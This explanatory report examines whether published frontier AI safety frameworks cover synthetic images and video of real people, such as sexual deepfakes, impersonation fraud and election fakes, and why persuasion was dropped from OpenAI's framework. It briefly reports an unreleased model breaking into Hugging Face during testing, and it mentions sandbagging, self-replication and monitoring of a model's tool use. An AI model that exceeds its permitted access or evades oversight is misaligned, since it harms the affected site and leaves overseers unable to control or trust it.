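# Do frontier AI safety frameworks cover synthetic images and video of real people?

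## What is a frontier safety framework, and what other documents govern image and video models?

A frontier safety framework is a public document in which an AI developer names the most severe risks its models might create, describes how capable a model would have to be to create them, and commits to steps it will take if a model becomes that capable. These steps range from tightening security to not releasing the model. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, lists twelve companies that had published a framework by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA.

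Several of these companies also offer tools that generate images or video from a text prompt or a photograph. People have used such tools to make deepfakes, which are fabricated footage of real people. Some makers of these tools have no framework. ByteDance is not among the twelve companies that do, and neither are the developers of Stable Diffusion and Flux, two image models that anyone can download.

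### Where the frameworks came from

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), Anthropic worked with METR on the policy, and METR published a broader proposal later that month. OpenAI released a trial version of its Preparedness Framework before the end of the year. Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI policy, described the common structure as an "if-then commitment": if a model has a certain capability, the developer must have certain safeguards in place. He argued that a company could make this commitment without believing that the capability was close, and that governments could later adopt whatever worked.

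Frontier safety frameworks spread through a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where sixteen companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would each publish one "focused on severe risks". The text, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces, limits the commitments to "frontier AI", meaning highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. A firm could reasonably read that definition as excluding a generator that only makes video. In a separate list of good practices, the companies also promised to help users tell whether audio or visual content is AI-generated. The text thus treats synthetic media as something to label, while the promise to withhold a model applies to severe risks, which each company would define for itself. When 27 governments agreed at the same summit to work on shared thresholds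 for such risks, the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* gave help with biological and chemical weapons as the example.

Four more companies signed later. Of the twenty, six had published no framework when METR updated its list of *Frontier AI Safety Policies* in December 2025: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Published frameworks change often, so any statement about what one covers needs a date. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, five of them from 2026.

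### From a named risk to a release decision

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that counts Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among its members, has described the sequence that most frameworks share. It begins with the choice of risks. Developers and outside specialists trace how someone might get from a model to a disaster, an exercise known as threat modelling. The Forum considers a framework most useful where the risk has four features:

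- The model adds danger beyond what existing tools already make possible. This addition is the marginal risk.
- The harm is severe and widespread. The Forum's yardstick is severe harm to many people, or economic damage in the tens of billions of dollars.
- There is a credible path to the harm, even if it is an unlikely one.
- The harm could arrive at once or prove irreversible, which leaves little time to react.

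For each risk, the developer then sets a capability threshold. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology, which METR quotes, is met when a model gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. To find out whether a model has reached the threshold, testers may give it expert-written questions or compare how far novices get with and without it. They try to draw out the model's full ability, because a weaker test would understate the danger.

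When a model crosses the threshold, the company protects its weights, the learned parameters that make up the model, against theft and restricts its use through refusals, filters and monitoring. The company then judges whether the remaining risk is low enough for release. The Seoul signatories promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not bring the risk below their thresholds. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. Cohere's framework, the only one for which METR lists child sexual exploitation as a covered risk, has neither kind of condition.

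A model's marginal risk depends on whether the developer compares it with the world as it stood in a fixed year or with whatever is available now. The Forum concedes that the second, moving baseline allows "risk creep", in which many models each add a little risk and the total grows without any single model crossing a threshold. This matters for image generation because free tools for abusing it were circulating before the large companies released their generators, so a company that reasons from marginal risk can conclude that one more generator changes little.

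The company also checks its own compliance with its framework. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research by more than 100 experts, notes that outside checks on compliance remain limited and that no standardised audit exists. It also notes that existing frameworks give less emphasis to some prominent risks, including non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), meaning sexual images of a person made or shared without their consent.

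### What governs the rest

The Forum says developers keep broader risk policies for everything a framework leaves out. For an image or video model, these policies consist of a few documents and controls, most of which take effect only after the company has decided to release the model.

| Document or control | Who writes or builds it | What it does | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier safety framework | The developer | Sets thresholds for the severe risks it lists | Yes, for a listed risk, if the developer judges that the model crosses the line |
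| Usage policy | The developer | Tells users what they may not make or do | No. It binds users who already have access |
| System card or model card | The developer | Reports how the developer trained and tested a model, and its limits | No. It accompanies the release |
| Product safeguards | The developer, or a company that builds on the model | Block requests, uploads or outputs, and mark files as AI-made | Not by themselves, though a developer may choose to wait until they work |
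| Voluntary pledges | Companies, with governments or charities | Set shared promises on labelling, testing or training data | Rarely. The Seoul text has an explicit promise to withhold a model |

A usage policy has legal force as part of the contract with the user, but the developer enforces it only after a violation, usually by closing the account. Product safeguards act when the user makes a request. They fail for open-weight models, because a user who has downloaded the weights can run the model without the safeguards.

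The voluntary pledges began in July 2023, when seven companies agreed to the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023). It included a promise to develop watermarks or provenance records (data showing where a file came from) for AI-made audio and visual content. GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* pointed out that text was apparently exempt.

Technology companies made pledges on particular harms in 2024. At the Munich Security Conference in February, twenty companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI, TikTok and X, signed an accord against deceptive AI content in that year's elections. In April, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Stability AI and others adopted the "Safety by Design" principles of Thorn, a child-protection charity, and the non-profit All Tech Is Human. In September, Adobe, Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft and OpenAI made commitments to the White House on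 image-based sexual abuse, including removing nude images from training data where appropriate. Of these pledges, the Safety by Design principles come closest to setting a condition for release. Signatories agree to evaluate models for child safety before releasing them, though each company decides what result is good enough.

Companies have kept such promises unevenly. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study that found that companies did best on provenance measures such as watermarking and worst on securing model weights. Provenance measures can help people avoid being fooled, but they do much less for the person shown in a sexual image because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, some content is harmful even when everyone knows it is synthetic.

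### How a generator makes footage of a person

Most current video generators are diffusion models. In training, engineers add random noise to a very large number of captioned clips and adjust the model until it can predict and remove the noise. The trained model can then start from pure noise and remove it step by step to produce a new clip. The user's text guides each step, and the model processes many frames together so that a face stays the same from one to the next. If the user supplies a photograph, the model uses it as the opening frame or as a reference for what the person looks like, and generates the movement. The model can also take an existing clip and replace the face or clothes while keeping the motion. Many systems add a matching voice. If a famous person appears often enough in the training data, a name in the prompt may be sufficient to produce their likeness, and users of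 open-weight models can further train a variant on pictures of anyone they choose.

*How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) traces the history of AI-made NCII from December 2017, when Reddit users were swapping celebrities' faces into pornography with software from independent programmers, to general-purpose models owned by large companies. The earlier tools took skill to use, but a "nudifier" app now needs one ordinary photograph, such as a yearbook picture, and a few minutes.

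### The harms and their scale

Bengio and colleagues list defamation, psychological abuse, fraud and blackmail among the harms that fake content does to people, and they warn that there is hardly any systematic data on how often these harms occur or how severe they are. Victims under-report out of embarrassment or fear, and most of the evidence comes from databases of incidents that someone noticed. The figures below therefore measure different things, and it would be a mistake to add them together.

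The most repeated statistic on NCII is that 96% of deepfake videos are pornographic. Bengio and colleagues cite it from a 2019 report by the firm Deeptrace, which predates today's video generators. It measures the share of deepfakes that are sexual, not how many exist. A 2024 survey found that 15% of UK adults reported having seen deepfake pornography, which measures exposure. The closest estimate of victims comes from another 2024 survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, in which 2.2%, or roughly 350 respondents, said that someone had generated intimate images of them without consent. The true share could well be higher, since many victims never learn that the images exist, though self-reports can also overstate it. Most victims are women and girls. Ding and colleagues cite a 2024 investigation by the American Sunlight Project that found tens of thousands of NCII items depicting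 26 members of the US Congress, 25 of them women.

The figures on child sexual abuse material (CSAM) come mostly from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity whose analysts find, assess and help remove it. They identified 8,029 realistic AI-made images and videos in 2025, 14% more than in 2024, according to the IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). The alarming increase was in videos, which rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,440 in 2025, with 2,230 in the most extreme category under UK law, according to The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026). The charity's headline figure, a rise of 26,362%, is arithmetically right but is so large mainly because the 2024 count was tiny. The total grew by only about a thousand while videos grew by more than three thousand, so the analysts must have found fewer AI-made stills than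 in 2024, if they counted both years in the same way.

AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery looks less common when counted by report, because one report can contain many images. The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) gives 491 reports for 2025, up from 193. The Internet Watch Foundation's (IWF) *Annual Report 2025* gives 311,610 confirmed reports in total, so AI-made material appeared in fewer than two in a thousand. All these figures count only what analysts found, so they miss material created privately. They also don't separate invented children from real ones, although the IWF stated in *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’* (2026) that the AI videos often show real and recognisable victims.

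The FBI published its first AI figures, which include impersonation fraud, in April 2026. PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams* reports 22,364 complaints in 2025 that referred to AI, with losses of $893 million. The law firm Alston & Bird notes that the category includes AI-written phishing emails as well as cloned voices and synthetic video, so the figures don't show how many complaints involved deepfakes. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that the FBI cautioned the total may be too low. A victim who never realised that the caller's voice was artificial would have no reason to mention AI. Even so, the year's losses, spread across thousands of separate complaints, were far below the tens of billions of dollars that the Frontier Model Forum associates with a catastrophic risk.

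The numbers are weakest for political deception. Bengio and colleagues cite a finding that AI-generated content makes up only about 1% of what social media users see flagged as misleading, which excludes fakes that nobody flagged. They suggest the figure might be low partly because getting a fake in front of people often costs more than making it.

There are reported cases of harassment, but no figure for how common it is. Schools have reported pupils using nudifier apps on classmates, mostly girls, and sexual deepfakes also occur in intimate partner abuse. One of the school studies that Bengio and colleagues cite is based on just 17 US educators. Their list has no separate entry for unwanted uses of a person's likeness that involve neither sexual content nor fraud, such as a stranger putting someone's face into a joke or an advertisement, and none of the surveys or complaint figures above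 measures such uses.

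## Do the published frameworks name synthetic images or video of real people?

The current OpenAI and Google frameworks do not name synthetic images or video of real people. The words "image", "video", "likeness", "deepfake", "NCII" and "CSAM" do not appear in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (added in May 2026) or Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). OpenAI comes closest in a note on why it stopped tracking persuasion, where it mentions its seat on the steering committee of C2PA, the body behind the main metadata standard for showing where a file came from. Google mentions "modality", the kind of data a model handles, once, in a list of factors its staff consider when deciding whether an updated model needs new tests.

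A company whose framework doesn't mention fabricated video could still cover it under a broader heading such as cyberattacks or manipulation. Whether it does depends on which risks the framework lists, how much damage they must cause for the framework to apply, and which models the company tests.

| Framework | The six words | Risks it covers | Damage that counts as severe | Models it applies to |
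|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025) | None | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | Deployments with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold for one of these risks |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | None | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; harmful manipulation; loss of control | Includes more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in losses, from a single incident | Models that fall under California's and the EU's frontier AI rules |
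| Google, Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.1 (April 2026) | None | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; AI research and misalignment | No figure | General-purpose models whose abilities are near or above those of Google's other models |

METR's December 2025 comparison gives a rougher answer for the other ten companies with frameworks, including Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon. Apart from Cohere's entry for child sexual exploitation, METR lists no risk for these companies that comes close to synthetic media of real people. It also noted that Cohere and NVIDIA emphasise risks specific to a field of use. A list of risks can't show whether a framework mentions images in passing, and the comparison is already out of date for Anthropic, which has since revised its policy.

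### Which OpenAI text is in force

OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI did this because it had concluded that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the framework's highest threshold for hacking ability, and because, during testing, another unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

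Version 2 appears to have governed OpenAI's releases at least through September 2026, while the company worked on a replacement. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a post of 1 September, rated Astra at that highest threshold and still linked to the April 2025 update. Four weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described a framework for the company's newer safety practices as still in progress. Neither reported cause of the rewrite involves images or video, so there is little reason to expect the rewrite to add them.

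### OpenAI's bar for severe harm

OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. This financial threshold is roughly ten times the Frontier Model Forum's, which is tens of billions. OpenAI doesn't say whether the damage must come from one event or may build up over many, or whether "grave injury" includes psychological injury. Both omissions matter because deepfakes mostly harm people one at a time and without injuring them physically.

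A risk that could reach the bar must then meet five criteria before OpenAI makes it a Tracked Category, meaning one for which it tests models and prepares safeguards:

- Plausible: someone can trace a causal path from the AI capability to severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests whose results closely follow the potential for that harm.
- Severe: at least one plausible account of how the harm comes about ends in severe harm as defined above.
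- Net new: people could not bring about the same outcome without frontier AI, using existing tools such as those available in 2021. The comparison takes in the scale, the cost and the kind of perpetrator.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to repair it.

OpenAI says it based these criteria partly on Meta's framework. The three categories that currently meet all five are biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement.

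A capability that falls short can still become a Research Category, which commits OpenAI to studying it further. There are five of these:

- long-range autonomy
- sandbagging, which means performing worse on tests than in real use
- autonomous replication
- undermining safeguards
- nuclear and radiological threats

OpenAI is thus willing to list a risk it cannot yet measure well if that risk could contribute to severe harm. Synthetic media is in neither group.

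OpenAI's five criteria overlap. Its definitions of plausible, measurable and instantaneous also include "severe harm", so a harm below the severity threshold strictly fails four criteria at once. The analysis is more informative if it applies that threshold only under "severe" and judges the other four criteria by the harm a fake actually does.

### Three fakes against the five criteria

The table applies the criteria in this looser way to a sexual deepfake of a private person, a fake executive who asks for money on a video call, and a fabricated video of a candidate released the night before an election. The verdicts are judgments, since OpenAI has not published an assessment like this.

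| Criterion | Sexual fake | Fake executive | Election-eve video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Passes | Passes | Passes for deceiving voters, weaker for changing the result |
| Measurable | Passes | Probably passes | Doubtful |
| Severe | Fails, unless "grave injury" includes psychological injury and victims add up | Fails | Fails |
| Net new | Depends on the comparison | Depends on what counts as the outcome | Depends on the cost |
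| Instantaneous or irremediable | Passes | Usually passes | Passes |

Sexual fakes do well on several criteria. The path to harm is short and familiar, as when a pupil uploads a classmate's photograph to a nudifier app and sends the result around the school. Testers could measure the capability by counting how often a generator produces a convincing nude from photographs of consenting adults. Once copies circulate, the victim has no reliable way to get them back.

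It is less clear whether the harm is net new. The celebrity fakes of 2017 came well before OpenAI's reference year of 2021, but making them took skill. OpenAI's wording allows for differences in cost and in the kind of perpetrator, so a fake that any teenager can make in minutes might count as new. But another part of the wording is whether the outcome is possible without frontier AI, and small, free tools already make such images, which suggests that the harm is not net new.

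The fake does not meet OpenAI's severity criterion because it has one victim, who usually suffers no physical injury. It could meet the criterion if OpenAI counted psychological injury and added victims together. About 2% of respondents in the 2024 ten-country survey reported being victims. Even if many of them were mistaken, the total across those countries' populations would far exceed the thousands of victims that OpenAI requires. OpenAI pairs "grave injury" with death, which suggests that it means physical injury, but the text does not rule out psychological injury.

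**The fake executive** is the easiest case to quantify. In the best-known example, according to press reports, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million in early 2024 after a video call with what looked like the chief financial officer and other colleagues. At $25 million each, it would take 4,000 such frauds to reach $100 billion and 8,000 to reach $200 billion, the smallest sum that strictly counts as "hundreds of billions".

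Most frauds are much smaller than that. Losses in the FBI's AI-related complaints for 2025 average about $40,000 each, so it would take five million such complaints to reach $200 billion. At the 2025 rate, losses would take about 224 years to reach that total. Under-reporting shortens this, but even if the true losses were ten times as high, it would take more than two decades.

The Preparedness Framework already adds up many smaller crimes in a similar way when it covers cyberattacks. OpenAI's "High" threshold includes a model that removes the bottlenecks to running cyberattacks at scale, and the danger it describes is a larger volume of existing kinds of attack. No single attack has to cost hundreds of billions of dollars. But a video generator would not reach that threshold, which covers automated operations against reasonably well-defended systems or the discovery of exploitable software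 flaws. Someone who impersonates an executive on video can deceive an employee without breaking into any system. OpenAI mentions social engineering, which means deceiving people into granting access or money, only under long-range autonomy, as a step that a model might take by itself during a cyberattack.

Whether the outcome is novel depends on how one describes it. If it is an employee sending company money to a criminal, fraudsters could already achieve that in 2021 with a well-written email. A convincing video meeting with several familiar colleagues would have been much harder to stage. The loss is immediate, though a bank can sometimes stop or reverse a payment.

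**The election-eve video** does not meet the severity threshold for a different reason. OpenAI's definition covers deaths, injuries and economic damage, and a wrongly decided election is none of these. No number of such videos would meet the threshold unless they led to violence or economic damage, and OpenAI would then be counting that harm, not the election itself.

This is also the hardest of the three harms to measure. Testers can find out how many viewers believe a video, but they can't easily tell how many would change their vote or stay at home. If distribution is the main cost, as Bengio and colleagues suggest, a better generator may not do proportionately more damage. The video meets the last criterion, since a candidate cannot answer it properly before the polls open and courts rarely order a new vote. As for novelty, a skilled team could have faked a short clip in 2021, but one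 person with no budget could hardly have.

### Which models OpenAI tests

A harm outside the listed categories might still get some attention if OpenAI put its image and video models through the framework's tests. OpenAI applies the framework to any new or updated deployment with "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" for which it has not already documented sufficient safeguards. It gives four examples:

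- every frontier model that it plans to release, such as its reasoning models o1 and o3
- any agentic system, meaning one that carries out tasks by itself, that is substantially more capable than earlier ones
- a significant change in how people can use an existing model, for instance if OpenAI releases its weights or adds major features
- a minor update or a smaller copy of a model that turns out to be unexpectedly capable

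OpenAI doesn't define "frontier model" in the text, and both of its examples are text-based reasoning systems. A leading video generator could be a frontier model in the sense that it is the best of its kind, yet have no realistic chance of helping anyone build a weapon. Image generation inside an existing chat model might count as a major new feature, but only if it made OpenAI's earlier assessment of that model out of date.

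OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a body of OpenAI staff, makes the final decision when it is unclear whether the framework applies. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms, and the chair makes the final decision within the group. The group only makes recommendations on whether to release a model. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, decides and may do so without the group, though the board of directors can reverse the decision. OpenAI promises to publish its test results for major deployments but makes no such promise about decisions that a model is out of scope, so outsiders may not learn that the group considered the question.

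Even if a video generator were in scope, OpenAI would test it only for its ability to help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI research. A model that could fabricate a perfect likeness of anyone would pass if it could not help much with any of these.

### OpenAI's second framework

The Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI wrote to meet legal duties in California and the EU, sets a much lower threshold for severe harm. It covers risks of more than 50 deaths, or of $1 billion in damage or losses from a single incident. Forty frauds the size of the reported Arup loss would total $1 billion, but they would have to form one incident. All the AI-related losses in the FBI's 2025 figures add up to less than $1 billion. OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

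Two of its four risk categories come close to covering harms from deepfakes. The first, harmful manipulation, includes election interference, so a fabricated election-eve video might qualify if it were part of a coordinated campaign. This is the only category for which OpenAI sets no capability levels, and it prefers to manage such risks by monitoring use after release. The second, loss of control, includes conduct that would amount to extortion if a human did it, but applies only when the model acts by itself. It therefore doesn't cover a person who uses a generator to blackmail someone with a sexual fake, or one who makes the fake out of malice and demands nothing.

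### Google's thresholds and definitions

Google works from scenarios and sets no numerical threshold for severe harm. Its staff identify the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, then define a Critical Capability Level as the minimum set of abilities a model would need for one of them. Without a figure, the framework is more flexible than OpenAI's but harder for outsiders to check, because nobody can calculate how many frauds would count as severe harm.

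The April 2026 version also introduced a lower tier, the Tracked Capability Level, for harm that is "significant" but not severe. So far Google has set these levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks and for misaligned models, and it says it may add others. This tier is the most obvious place in these frameworks for harms short of catastrophe, but Google has not proposed using it for synthetic media. Harmful manipulation is the only existing category that might cover fabricated footage. Its threshold concerns people whose beliefs and behaviour change through their interactions with the model, and someone who watches a fake video on social media has not interacted with the model that made it.

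Google's definition of a frontier model excludes some generators, whatever harm they might cause. A frontier model must show "significant generality", handle a wide range of tasks and have reasoning and agentic abilities close to or above those of Google's other models. A system that only turns text into video is unlikely to qualify. A general-purpose model that also produces images could qualify, but Google would test it for the four listed risks, not for harm to the people its images depict. Google may also run a lighter check for the listed capabilities on models that are not at the frontier, to see whether they need a full assessment.

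Google automatically deems the risk of a model acceptable for further development and release if the model reaches none of the thresholds, reasoning that it should lack the abilities needed to contribute substantially to the listed kinds of harm. For a video generator, this result would give no information about the risk from deepfakes.

If Google did add synthetic media, its two risk comparisons could lead to opposite conclusions. To decide whether a model has reached a misuse threshold, Google compares the harm with a world without generative AI. Convincing fakes took more skill and time in that world, so a capable generator would appear to add a good deal of danger. To decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, Google also considers what other public models can do. If they are equally capable and have few safeguards, it regards the marginal risk of its own release as probably low.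 Free image generators without filters are already in circulation, so Google could judge a release acceptable even after finding that the model had reached the threshold.

### What happens below the bar

Both companies say that other safety work deals with lesser harms. OpenAI states that its "safety stack" covers many risks below its definition of severe harm, and that it set the bar high so that the worst risks get attention proportionate to their size. Google says its framework complements its broader safety practices, and that it may apply stricter safeguards than the framework requires because of other considerations. A company can therefore put strict filters on a deepfake generator, or delay its launch, even if its framework doesn't mention such tools.

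Such a product has no threshold, published in advance, that obliges the company to act. The Astra case shows how much such a threshold can require. OpenAI said on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, though it had not yet established that it had. From the same day, according to Constantin, OpenAI applied new monitoring whenever Astra used tools. The monitors check every token, the small units in which a model processes text, and are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes. They add about 20% to the computing power required.

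OpenAI also paused about two weeks of training aimed at preparing models for release. By November, the company was holding back models such as GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Neither OpenAI's nor Google's framework commits the company to similar steps when tests suggest that a generator can produce sexual images of real people.

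## What happened to persuasion, the category that once reached video models?

OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Persuasion was the only category under which the company had reported a possible risk from Sora, its video generator. Google added a category called harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, and OpenAI included one with the same name in its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026. Both partly overlap with the old persuasion category. Google's wording fits a chatbot better than a fake video, and OpenAI has not published a level of manipulative ability at which it would hold a model back.

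### How OpenAI graded persuasion in 2023

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, adopted in December 2023, listed persuasion as one of four tracked risks, alongside cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; and model autonomy. OpenAI (2023) defined persuasion as convincing people to change their beliefs, or to act on them, through "both static and interactive model-generated content". Static content is material that people only read, hear or watch, so a fabricated video could count even if its viewers never used the model.

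OpenAI graded models by comparing them with human persuaders. Strong persuasion usually takes a person a lot of work, such as a one-to-one conversation or a polished podcast. A model could produce persuasion up to its own skill level with almost no human effort, so each level describes the kind of human persuasion that a model would make easy to produce.

| Level | What the model can produce | The danger OpenAI described | Could OpenAI release it? |
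|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Content as persuasive as a low-quality article | Negligible, because such articles are already common | Yes |
| Medium | Content as persuasive as an op-ed in a reputable newspaper, or a conversation with a typical person | Help for biased journalism, voter drives, typical scams and targeted phishing | Yes |
| High | Content as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent" | Dramatic effects on elections | No, but development could continue |
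| Critical | Content that can get almost anyone to act against their natural interest | Control of nation-states, theft of secrets, interference with democracy | No, and development had to stop |

OpenAI planned to score each model twice. Testers would first measure the worst case by removing the model's safeguards and training it further for the misuse in question. They would then test the model with its safeguards on, and this second score would decide whether OpenAI could release it. OpenAI could still release a model with "high" persuasive ability if filters and other measures lowered its score to "medium".

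The rule allowed OpenAI to release a model at the medium level, even though the company expected such a model to significantly help typical scammers, much as if they had hired a large, cheap and moderately skilled workforce. A video generator that helped thousands of ordinary fraudsters could therefore have been released.

It is also unclear where a fake video belongs on this scale. Most of OpenAI's examples are articles and conversations, which persuade through argument. Fabricated footage can persuade because viewers think it shows a real event. A fake clip of a candidate accepting a bribe could contain no argument and still do more damage than an op-ed. Sexual deepfakes don't fit the scale, since they humiliate the person shown whether or not anyone believes them.

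OpenAI called its thresholds speculative and expected to refine them, but it described the four categories as an attempt to find the smallest set of "tripwires" for any catastrophe it could reasonably envision. It placed its tests for deception and social engineering under persuasion, so persuasion was the natural category for a convincing fake.

### What OpenAI concluded about Sora

OpenAI applied the four categories to its video generator Sora in the *Sora System Card* (December 2024). The company said it had no evidence that Sora posed a significant risk in cyberattacks, weapons or autonomy. It reasoned that these risks come from models that interact with computer systems, scientific knowledge or autonomous decision-making, and that a tool that only makes video could not do so.

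OpenAI wrote that Sora's abilities "could pose potential risk from persuasion" and gave impersonation, misinformation and social engineering as examples. It responded with measures to stop users from generating well-known public figures, and with metadata, watermarks and fingerprinting to help identify Sora's videos. It justified the identification tools by arguing that a video's power to persuade may depend on whether viewers know it is AI-made.

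The card doesn't give Sora a persuasion level, either before or after safeguards, and it reports no test of how persuasive the videos were. The 2023 rule allowed a release only at "medium" or below, and the card doesn't explain how OpenAI decided that Sora met it. The closest test it reports measured how often a filter for deceptive election content recognised forbidden requests, but not how many viewers would believe a video that the filter missed.

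OpenAI had already measured persuasion in a medium other than text. The *GPT-4o System Card* (August 2024) reports an experiment on the model's voice with more than 3,800 participants. The AI-voiced clips shifted their opinions 78% as much as clips by human speakers did. OpenAI rated the model's voice "low" for persuasion and its text just inside "medium". The company could have run a similar experiment with Sora's videos, although it would have had to choose whether to compare them with genuine footage, a written account of the same event, or a fake made with older tools.

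The Sora assessment was thin, but it connected deepfakes to the framework. OpenAI had publicly acknowledged that video impersonation belonged to a category with a release rule. If later versions of Sora became much more convincing, outsiders could have asked what level they had reached.

### Why OpenAI dropped the category

Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, dropped the persuasion category. OpenAI said the framework now focused on risks that met its definition of severe harm and that "Persuasion category risks do not fit the criteria for inclusion". It didn't say which of its five criteria persuasion failed, but severity is the most likely, since the same sentence mentions the definition of severe harm. In 2023, a dramatic effect on an election had been enough for a "high" rating, but the 2025 definition covers only deaths, grave injuries and economic damage.

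OpenAI dropped persuasion because it changed its criteria, and it did not present evidence that its models had become less persuasive. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) noted that recent models had risen to "medium" in this category. OpenAI abolished the low and medium levels for every risk at the same time, so it would have stopped reporting a "medium" score for persuasion even if it had kept the category. It also did not make persuasion a Research Category, the status it gave to nuclear and radiological threats when it stopped tracking them.

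In the framework and in OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the announcement that came with it, the company listed other ways in which it would deal with persuasion:

- its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, under which it prohibits the use of its products to manipulate political views
- restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying
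- investigations of misuse, including influence operations, which are covert campaigns to sway public opinion
- research on how models persuade people and form relationships with them
- its work on the C2PA metadata standard, and its support for bills on AI content provenance in Florida and California

Only the provenance work is specific to media files. Most of the other measures concern politics, and OpenAI doesn't mention impersonation or social engineering in its explanation, though these were two of the three examples it had given for Sora. The general investigations of misuse could still catch a fraudster who clones an executive's face. But none of these measures would require OpenAI to delay a model that reaches a certain level of ability.

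OpenAI's broader argument was that many persuasion risks need solutions at a "systemic or societal level". This is partly convincing for fabricated video, because the harm a fake does depends partly on who spreads it, whether platforms label it and whether viewers have learned to doubt what they see, and no single developer controls these things. But the damage from cyberattacks also depends on how well other organisations defend their systems, and OpenAI kept its thresholds for cyberattacks while also promising to work on public defences.

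### How critics answered

Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, found safety experts divided over the new version. One anonymous researcher from outside OpenAI thought terms of service were a reasonable way to handle malicious persuasion. He argued that the risk is hard to evaluate before release and more amorphous than help with a chemical attack or hacking. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* also accepts the removal of persuasion, in a footnote, and expresses more concern about the thresholds for cyberattacks.

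Persuasion is hard to test, but the GPT-4o experiment shows that OpenAI could measure part of the risk. It could not easily measure whether a shift in opinion would change an election result. That is a better reason to treat a score cautiously than to stop producing one, since the framework's own Research Categories exist for dangers that OpenAI can't yet measure rigorously. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made the related complaint that the framework as a whole applies only to specific, named and measurable things that might go wrong.

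Other critics thought OpenAI had misjudged who persuasion could hurt. Courtney Radsch, a senior fellow at Brookings and two other policy institutes, told Goldman and Kahn that it could be "existentially dangerous to individuals", such as children or people who know little about AI. Her objection is really to the framework's bar for severe harm, which would exclude such cases whatever categories the framework contained.

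Oren Etzioni, founder of TrueMedia, a maker of tools against AI-manipulated content, called the removal a mistake because language models were growing more persuasive. He wondered whether OpenAI was simply chasing revenue, but offered no evidence. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, who was more neutral, thought OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or cover it in its rules on how people use its models. He described AI's persuasive power in politics as "still a contested issue".

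Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology said it would be troubling if companies gave a risk lower priority just as their systems were "inching up" on it. A move from low to medium was modest on OpenAI's scale, and the 2023 rule permitted it. The larger loss is that nobody outside the company will know if a later model reaches "high". Bogen also complained that developers had used technical definitions of "frontier" to avoid publishing safety evaluations. That complaint applies equally to video generators, which can fall outside a company's definition of "frontier".

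None of the people Goldman and Kahn quote on persuasion mentions video. Their article reports that OpenAI had previously refused to release anything above "medium" and would now consider releasing "high risk" models with suitable precautions. This change is smaller than it sounds because the earlier limit applied to a model's score after safeguards, while the current thresholds describe its abilities before them. OpenAI still requires safeguards before it releases a model at the High threshold.

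### What changed with Sora 2

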